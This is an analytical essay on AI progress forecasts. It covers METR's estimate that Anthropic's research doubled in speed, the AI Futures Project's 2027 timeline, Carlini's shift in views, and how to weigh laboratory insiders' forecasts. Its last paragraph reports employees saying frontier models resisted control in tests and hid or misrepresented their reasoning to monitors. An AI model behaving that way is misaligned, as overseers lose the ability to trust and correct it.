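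Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three steps. Better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks that, given recent evidence, the first step seems much stronger than he had believed. He has learned less about the second, because a doubling of speed rules out only the most severe shortages of computing power for experiments. A shortage could still slow progress a little later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. Davidson now thinks both full automation of AI research and a runaway acceleration afterwards are more likely, but he considers the runaway "far from inevitable".

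### What METR found at Anthropic

The recent evidence comes mostly from one investigation. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed around 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR had no unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

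The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the recent rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, which helps explain the wide range of 1.3 to 3 times around METR's overall estimate of a doubling.

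When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first would mean the headline estimate is too high, while the second would leave it mostly unchanged.

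dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the points fit a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. METR had argued against a jump with no acceleration, but a jump combined with acceleration would fit quite well. A jump from building a larger model adds to the score once, whereas a steeper slope adds to it every month. If dprkay is right, a forecast that assumes growth at the full 1.9 times the old rate would therefore be too high.

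METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, although it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't follow METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to withhold information that could help its competitors. METR kept the right to describe what was missing. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain how to put it together.

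The assessment also set off an argument about the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. Cotra describes it as requiring progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's models of 15 July might already have crossed their early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In early November Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. People disagreed about when this milestone was reached even though it had been defined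 in advance with a number, so they seem unlikely to agree any better on when AGI, a vaguer milestone, arrives.

### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted that coding would be fully automated three to five years later than the group's previous model had predicted. This was in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

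The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. The table gives median dates for the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman AI researcher.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
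| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo lowered the required time horizon and shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four. By August the group was uneasy about relying on time horizons, because nobody knew which horizon, if any, would amount to full automation. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two methods. One used AI companies' revenue, and the other, which the group preferred, used how much AI speeds up programmers.

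Their simplest version of this second method assumes that the gain from AI doubles at a steady rate. The gain is the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers were working twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

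The date depends heavily on the starting speed-up, for which the group had conflicting evidence. A METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an April survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

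All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues considered mildly encouraging. Their individual forecasts still differed widely. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

METR's assessment came out less than three months later. Its headline figures were a doubled pace of progress and an AI share of about 80%. Lifland and colleagues used them to estimate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives about the same answer. If AI accounts for 80% of one doubling, it speeds progress up by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74, and other causes contribute the remaining factor of about 1.15. With the same 80% share, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2, and its high figure of 3 implies about 2.4.

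A speed-up of 1.7 was far more than the group's model had predicted. Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. So the group kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, and in those the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler extrapolations. One extended the recent improvement in "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, and gave July or September 2027. Another extended the speed-ups that employees reported and gave mid-2028. The group weighed these results together to reach its forecast of 2027.

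They don't yet know why the model failed. One of their leading explanations is that AI coding is already close to the automated-coder level, so AI contributes more to research than it does in the model. They also considered changing the model's settings or structure, but called this analysis highly preliminary. The August estimate that programmers were working only twice as fast may have been too low, and much too low if Cotra is right that research work has sped up about tenfold. Another possibility, which Davidson mentions, is that recent training methods made progress easier for any given amount of effort. That would make AI's contribution smaller, but it would also mean that extra research effort produces more progress than he had thought.

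The assumption that nobody deliberately slows down also matters. The group had clarified in August that its dates describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically possible, so a forecast of what will actually happen has to allow for a slowdown. If the milestone has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 when nobody slows down, and there is a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 45%. Arrival in 2027 then goes from likely to unlikely without any change of view about the technology.

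It is also odd to use a model for a more dramatic forecast after finding that it has failed. The simulated futures that remained had very low probability under the model. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, it may also be wrong about what happens next in those futures. The simpler extrapolations avoid this problem, but several also rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent sources would be.

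A surprising measurement may also be wrong. Someone who fully trusted the model would have given a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7. If METR were five times as likely to report such a figure when it was true as when it was false, the report should have raised that person's estimate to only about 17%. The group could reasonably raise its estimate much more, because it had never fully trusted its model and had other evidence that AI was improving quickly. But someone who considers METR's evidence weaker, perhaps because so much of it is hidden, could use the same method and reasonably arrive at a later date.

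Another objection is that most of the index's benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, whereas a superhuman AI researcher would also have to decide which questions are worth asking. Even the two models at the top of Epoch's index fell short when Hong tested them on real work. Scores could keep rising at twice the old rate while this kind of judgment improved slowly. In the bottleneck formula, u would keep growing while s hardly grew.

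Mowshowitz, however, emphasises that METR has so far not found the strong diminishing returns one would expect if a bottleneck were already slowing research. Repeating the assessment in late 2027 would be a good test. If a fixed 40% of research work can't be sped up, the pace should level off at no more than about two and a half times the historical rate, however good the models become at the rest. A pace of four or five times the historical rate would mean that AI had taken over much of that 40% too.

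## Why experienced practitioners can become less certain

Trends can't show whether AI progress will keep accelerating or level off, and some people who work with AI every day have become less sure of the answer as they have learned more. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for finding ways to break machine-learning systems, is a useful example because he has published his old opinions, his change of mind and several later updates.

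### How Carlini changed his mind

In his talks from about 2018 to 2021, Carlini treated language models as fun toys with no practical use. He kept this view through GPT-2, GPT-3 and PaLM, a Google model that could explain jokes. He thought it obvious that predicting the next word could not produce more than a few paragraphs of coherent text, and he was fairly sure that such a model would never form an internal picture of the world. By March 2025 he found language models extremely useful in his own work, and he wrote that they had passed any limit he might once have set.

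Limits that other people proposed had not held up much better. Some thought models could not learn from a handful of examples, but OpenAI's o3 had solved abstract puzzles that way, at great expense. Others thought a model could never surpass its training data, but models trained on games between weak chess players had learned to play better than any of those players. A third argument was that models can't reason many steps ahead because they do only a fixed amount of computation for each word. Models got around this by writing out their intermediate steps. Carlini thought producing new knowledge was perhaps the last barrier he could name, though he found it hard to define because "new" usually means applying old ideas to different problems. The proofs of the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis have since made that barrier hard to defend.

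He compares these claims with attempts to reach the moon by building taller towers and then hot-air balloons. Physics explains why neither will ever get there. Nobody knows of a comparable law for language models, so a claim that they will never do something is only an assumption.

There could be a ceiling even without a known law that sets one, and Carlini still believed that something fundamental would stop exponential growth, though he admitted he had "no earthly idea" what. His only argument was that people who scale a technology across many orders of magnitude usually run into unforeseen problems. Training data, computing power or funding might run out, as funding did for the American space programme. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had just released, seemed to him only slightly better than GPT-4. But he wondered whether the burden of proof had shifted to people like him, since the trend had already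 held across six orders of magnitude.

Carlini therefore thought it plausible that within three to five years models would outperform human experts at most economically useful thinking, but also that they would only be cheaper and somewhat better than before. He expected something in between. He wrote that this made him the sceptic among San Francisco's AI safety researchers, while ordinary programmers thought he was crazy.

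### Writing down what would change one's mind

Carlini advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name a specific thing that models can't do, and to commit in advance to admitting a mistake if a model does it. He advises people who are simply unimpressed to write down the least impressive demonstration that would change their minds. A solution to P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science, wouldn't be a useful choice because it would impress anybody. Writing the standard down makes it harder to raise each time a model meets it.

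He also said he would become much more sceptical of rapid growth if, within a year or two, nobody had shown how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. This was an easy test to pass, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had already done almost exactly this kind of training. It had asked one of its models to solve hard problems and trained it further on the attempts that succeeded. His signs of a plateau were more models like GPT-4.5 and investors losing interest. The first sign is hard to see in a year when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7%.

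### How sure his readers were

Carlini's readers were much more confident than he thought anyone should be. In February 2025, Carlini (2025) analysed the 90% intervals they had given for his 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For one question, they predicted what share of the other participants the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Their intervals for 2027 were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them.

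For example, suppose that five of ten readers answer "50% to 80%" and the other five "85% to 99%", and each is 90% confident that the result will fall inside their range. The two ranges don't overlap, so at most five readers can be right, whatever the result. Their average chance of being right is therefore at most 50%, and an unexpected breakthrough can't explain the gap between that and the 90% they claimed.

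Some readers put their upper limit below 50%, even though Carlini thought an existing model, OpenAI's o1, could probably already beat half the field in some contest. He suspected such readers had last tried AI in early 2023. Others were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. He saw the same overconfidence on every question, both in people who expected AGI soon and in those who dismissed AI as a fad.

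### How evidence can increase doubt

Carlini learned a lot about language models and ended up less sure about them, which can be a rational response to evidence. Suppose that in early 2025 an engineer is 90% sure that AI progress will soon level off and gives a 10% chance that it will continue. She writes down a test of whether a team of AI agents can write a working C compiler within a year. (A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a computer can run.) She gives the agents a 5% chance of succeeding if progress is about to level off and a 45% chance if it continues.

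A year later the agents succeed. Success was nine times as likely under continued growth as under a plateau, so she should divide her odds on a plateau by nine. This takes them from 9:1 to 1:1, lowering her confidence in a plateau from 90% to 50%.

Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can be measured in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If p is the probability of one answer, the uncertainty is

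H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0.47 bits at 90% and 1 bit at 50%. The engineer has learned something important and is about twice as uncertain as before. The table shows what would happen if she met more surprises of the same strength.

| Surprises so far | Chance of a plateau | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| One | 50% | 1 bit |
| Two | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| Three | 1% | 0.10 bits |

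Her doubt is greatest halfway through changing her mind. If the evidence keeps pointing the same way, she will end up more confident in the opposite view than she was in her original one. This assumes that the surprises are independent. Three impressive demonstrations of the same model would count for much less, because they might all have the same cause.

A colleague who began 90% sure of continued growth would be about 99% sure after the first surprise. The same demonstration can therefore make one person less certain and another more certain.

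The engineer also should not have expected to end up with more doubt. By her figures, the agents had only a 9% chance of success. If they had failed, she would have become about 94% sure of a plateau. Averaged over both outcomes, her uncertainty would fall from 0.47 bits to 0.39. Evidence reduces doubt on average, and it increases doubt mainly for people who were confident and then saw something unexpected.

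### What Carlini has written since joining Anthropic

Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic a week after publishing his essay. One reason was his frustration with how hard it had become to publish research at Google, according to Willison in *Career Update*. In November 2025, Carlini disclosed in *Are large language models worth it?* that he would gain financially if language models succeeded, but he still couldn't say which future was coming. He was impressed that the best score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, had risen from 55% to 92% in about a year. But he doubted that the test measured graduate-level ability in general, because a question that is hard for a graduate student may not be hard for a model.

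By then he was writing if-then statements that he could hold himself to later. One might be that he supports letting anyone download a model as long as it can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. If a model ever could, he would already have decided how to respond.

The compiler in the engineer's example is also real. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini described setting 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write one from scratch. After two weeks and just under $20,000, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. The previous model's compiler had passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. The new one still had serious limits. The programs it compiled ran slowly, it relied on an existing compiler for one step, and by the end each new feature tended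 to break an old one. Even so, Carlini had not expected anything close to it so early in the year, and he found it exciting and unsettling. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, relays his conclusion that design and judgment matter more once AI can do the implementation.

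In March 2026, Carlini told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever about the security flaws he had been finding with Claude, including one that had been in Linux for 22 years. He said that scaling works, which he "didn't want to believe", and would probably keep working for the foreseeable future. He expected the world to look quite different in a small number of years, but agreed that he had to recalibrate when a host pointed out that it already did after a few months. He didn't give probabilities, but he seems to have moved down the table, from confident scepticism through wide uncertainty to a fairly firm belief that progress will continue for now.

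### When experience is a poor guide

People who use AI every day can also be wrong about what it does for them. METR showed this in early 2025 with a randomised trial of 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

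The table gives the predictions and the result for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time when the programmer could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The programmers thought AI had saved them 20% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it. The confidence interval for the slowdown was 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even the low end is far from a 20% saving. They misjudged the effect of AI even though they were usually right about which tasks would take longer.

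Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could easily be mistaken for taking less time.

These programmers were working on large, old projects that they knew extremely well, so AI had less to contribute. Becker and colleagues thought AI might speed people up a lot in new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) worried that readers would take the result to mean AI tools were useless, even though METR had recently shown that AI could complete tasks that take people an hour or two.

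In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second study with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR considers the data too unreliable to support the 18% productivity gain that some people online reported.

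The study had problems because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR was paying $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial, and some people declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Leaving out the tasks that AI speeds up most can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer leaves out the long task, the study will find no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. The AI Futures Project had to weigh those low estimates against much higher ones from Anthropic's staff.

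Other methods give higher numbers that are also hard to trust. METR (2026) used records of seven of its own staff using Claude Code to estimate that the tool cut the time their tasks took by a factor of 1.5 to 13, which it treated as a soft upper limit on their real gain. METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median reported speed-up from AI was 3 times, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display in an hour instead of two days, but the display might not matter much to the project. Around the same time, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

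METR's own staff gave lower estimates of the gain in value than any other group in the survey. METR suspects that its staff were more accurate because they knew about the first trial, but that knowledge could also have made them overcorrect. METR was able to check the public work of two people who reported gains of ten times or more, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### Practitioners who became more certain

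Neither Carlini's exercise nor METR's trial shows that experts in general are less certain than other people. Carlini noticed that readers who thought a training run might cost tens of billions of dollars gave wider ranges than those who were sure it would stay below a billion. But a range from today's costs to tens of billions has to be wide, so this is weak evidence about the effect of knowledge, and Carlini didn't compare experts with other readers. METR did ask experts, and their guesses were further from the truth than the programmers', but it asked for a single best guess instead of a range.

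Some practitioners have become more certain. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer of Linux, who used to receive AI-written security reports that were obviously wrong. About a month before he spoke, "the world switched" and good reports began to arrive. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used software project curl, was spending hours a day on such reports, many of them very good. Both men could check each report against the code, so they quickly learned that AI can find real flaws, but nobody can check in the same way whether progress will continue until 2030.

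Experienced people still disagree. Yann LeCun has worked on neural networks for decades and is confident that language models are a dead end, while the AI Futures Project has become more confident that AI will soon take over AI research. So experience doesn't always make experts less certain. More accurately, people lose certainty when events contradict something they were sure of, and gain it when they can test a narrow question repeatedly.

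### Direction, timing and consequences

It also matters what someone is uncertain about. They may be unsure whether AI will keep improving, how soon it will reach a given level, or what will happen when it does. In March 2025 Carlini was unsure even whether AI would keep improving. A year later he had little doubt that models would keep improving for the foreseeable future, but the pace still surprised him. He was much less sure about the consequences. At the end of his November essay, he answered "I don't know" to the question of whether language models are worth their risks.

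In *When will language models be good enough?*, the machine-learning researcher Raffel (2026) worries less about a technical ceiling than about cost. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, and Boeing's main project was a supersonic one. Supersonic flight was possible but too expensive and too loud, and most airliners today still look like the slower 747. Raffel cites estimates that the cost of training a leading model grows about fivefold a year, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight months. If both trends continued for two years, a company that now spends $10 billion on training would have to spend $250 billion to stay at the frontier, while matching its current model would take only an eighth of the computing power it takes now.

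Raffel suspects that much smaller models will be good enough for most purposes. A taco recipe, for example, doesn't require a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. This seems right for recipes, but AI companies, unlike ordinary customers, can use a better model to help build the next one, so they may have reason to keep paying for improvements.

Becoming more certain that AI will keep improving can make someone less certain about the consequences. If Carlini knew that progress was about to stop, he would advise researchers to concentrate on harms like those AI already causes. If he knew that models would soon be able to do any task a person can, he would have to consider mass unemployment, constant surveillance, engineered diseases and loss of control over AI itself. The consequences are uncertain even if AI can do only 90% of the work in some profession, because companies could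 keep their staff and make far better products, or they could dismiss most of their staff. Carlini expects them to choose dismissals. He now spends about half his time on dangers he would once have called science fiction.

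## How to weigh forecasts made inside AI laboratories

Since joining Anthropic, Carlini has had a closer view of the technology and a financial stake in it. Most people who forecast AI from inside a laboratory are in the same position. They know things that outsiders don't, but working there can distort what they believe and what they say in public.

### What insiders know

Insiders use models that the public may never see. In August 2026 Anthropic described one called "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding and found it noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Both details would help a forecaster, since a modest improvement is also informative.

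Insiders also know what failed. If a company spent a billion dollars on a larger model that was barely better than the last one, it might quietly release something else. The staff would then have good reason to expect slower progress, but outsiders wouldn't know about the failure.

Research productivity and spending plans are just as hard to see from outside. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AI companies own the most informative data on how much AI helps with AI research, such as records of code changes. An employee may also know how many chips the company has ordered for 2028, and so roughly how large its training runs could be.

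Some of this advantage is only a head start. If employees see each model six months before the public does, they know in December 2026 what outsiders will learn by June 2027. Half a year or so can matter a lot. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder about two years earlier. But a head start helps much less with a forecast for 2040, which depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

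### What distorts their forecasts

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to want to build it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 equally knowledgeable graduates expect AGI within ten years. If half of those 200 join AI laboratories but only 5% of the other 800 do, about 71% of the new staff (100 of 140) will expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of all the graduates, purely because of who chose to join.

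Forecasts made inside a laboratory also depend on who stays there. The remaining staff are on average more confident that AGI is near when bored sceptics leave, and calmer about it when frightened people leave.

AI executives have a financial incentive to predict AI that is both enormously capable and quite manageable. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that company leaders have the best view of the next generation of models but also have reason to hype their work and raise funds. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that, before going public, OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks.

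Sarma and colleagues accept, up to a point, that companies' spending is more trustworthy than their talk because they can lose the money. But they note that the companies that invest the most are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so the spending doesn't independently confirm the forecasts. A company that gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 might still spend heavily if it thought that falling behind a rival would ruin it.

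Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. For example, ten researchers might all raise their forecasts after watching the same demonstration.

Secrecy makes these problems harder to correct. Outsiders can't check reasoning they can't read, and even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, had to publish its assessment with most of the best evidence removed. Insiders also miss evidence from other companies. If three companies had tried an idea and failed without telling anyone, researchers at a fourth might still think it promising.

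Being good at AI research doesn't make someone good at forecasting AI progress. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarises research showing that experts do better on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and worse on unique tasks without it. A researcher may learn within a week which of two training methods works better, but may wait decades to learn whether a forecast of AGI was right.

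Many superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, have the opposite weakness of knowing little about AI. Sarma and colleagues say there is no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give forecasting skill and AI expertise.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs hard work from progress that needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long hard work will take, and knowing about staff and chip orders should help them. New ideas are much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which they said showed no sign of being close to a solution, and which Alpöge and Claude proved 14 years later.

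### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to write a school textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

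Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but nobody used the book.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman calls the team's original method the inside view, because they extrapolated from their own plan and the chapters they had written. The outside view starts from what happened to similar projects and then adjusts for what is special about this one. Fox already knew about the other teams, which seems the most relevant detail for AI laboratories. His estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's because he hadn't connected that knowledge to it until someone asked. A researcher absorbed in a promising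 method could just as easily forget how many promising methods have failed.

However, Kahneman says that the accuracy of Fox's figures was surely a fluke, and that the outside view works only if the class of comparable cases is "properly chosen". There is no agreed class for AI. Many past predictions of human-level AI failed, which is a reason for scepticism, and the history of electricity suggests that adoption will be slow. Yet Armstrong and Sotala also count the futurist Ray Kurzweil's argument as an outside view, and he argues that AI will improve exponentially because so many other measures of computing have. Anyone can pick the class that supports what they already believe. There is also no record of finished AGI projects to compare with, as there was for the textbook teams Fox remembered.

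This objection is strongest against forecasts of AGI itself, because smaller questions often have comparable cases. For example, a listener can compare OpenAI's goal of an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 with other dates that technology companies have announced, and check how often the companies met them. A forecast that hospitals will adopt AI within two years can be compared with how quickly they adopted earlier software.

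### Whether insiders predict earlier dates

Armstrong and Sotala also analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some as early as the 1950s. They reported that experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and 15 predictions that had already failed. About 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. This suggests that expertise hardly matters, and Sarma and colleagues repeated the finding in 2026.

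Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of expert and non-expert predictions rests on a spreadsheet error, which they acknowledge. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing which predictions relied on "expert authority", roughly an expert's unexplained opinion, rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec appeared in both groups.

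The predictions differ greatly by profession. The medians below come from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, and the other columns come from Armstrong's new analysis, which is based on a slightly different set of predictions.

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | Share predicting AI in 10–25 years | Share predicting more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
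| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that selection bias probably makes AGI researchers' predicted dates too early, perhaps by as much as the roughly two decades between their dates and those of other AI researchers. But it acknowledges that AGI researchers may instead have known more. The samples are also very small, with 13 predictions since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and six from each of the remaining groups.

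If people in AI laboratories did know more, others should have moved their forecasts towards the laboratories' dates as that knowledge spread. This has happened to some extent. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though for a definition of AGI that is fairly easy to meet. The tendency of optimists to join laboratories can't explain why people outside the field changed their minds, although the optimists may have been lucky rather than better informed.

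Surveys avoid relying on whoever chose to publish a prediction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published researchers in 2023 and checked whether some groups were more likely to take part. But everyone they asked had chosen to work on AI. The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Their median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is far larger than the one between AGI researchers and their colleagues. An insider's early date may therefore reflect how the insider defines AGI rather than secret knowledge.

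Sarma and colleagues add that experts disagree widely even about specific milestones. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040 at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. OpenAI published its solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in 2026.

More recent surveys find little difference between the forecasts of AI experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked both groups in the spring to forecast the year when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming that this happened before 2100. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the groups mostly agreed about AI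 progress more generally, but that experts tended to expect more progress where the groups disagreed.

The leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than everyone else. In January 2025 they were predicting it in two to five years, according to 80,000 Hours. Better information could explain part of that gap, but so could selection effects and financial incentives.

### How much an insider's word should count

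The engineer's method for her compiler test also works for insiders' forecasts. Suppose insiders say "AGI is close" 90% of the time when it is close and 60% of the time when it isn't. In 200 cases, half of them with AGI close, they would say so 150 times and be right in 90 of them. A listener who initially put the chance that AGI is close at 50% should therefore raise it to 60% after hearing the forecast.

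Outside auditors might report that AGI is close in 80% of the cases where it is and 20% of the cases where it isn't. They miss AGI more often than the insiders do but raise far fewer false alarms, so a report from them that AGI is close moves the listener's estimate to 80%. The table also shows the listener's estimate after either source says that AGI is not close.

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if AGI is close | Chance if it isn't | Listener moves from 50% to |
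|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders say it is close | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Insiders say it isn't | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| The audit says it is close | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| The audit says it isn't | 20% | 80% | 20% |

If laboratory researchers who usually predict rapid progress began to say that it had stalled, investors should take them very seriously. Their denial would be as informative as one from the auditors.

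Insiders could raise false alarms 60% of the time and still be sincere, since a belief that AGI is close may be what led them to the job. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be mistaken.

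Hearing from more insiders helps only if their judgments are independent. Each independent insider who says that AGI is close multiplies the listener's odds by 1.5 (90% divided by 60%), so ten would raise the odds from 1:1 to about 58:1, or 98%. If all ten were repeating what they had heard at the same meeting, the listener should stay close to 60%, as if only one had spoken.

### The employees who spoke to Axios

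*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their strongest models. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

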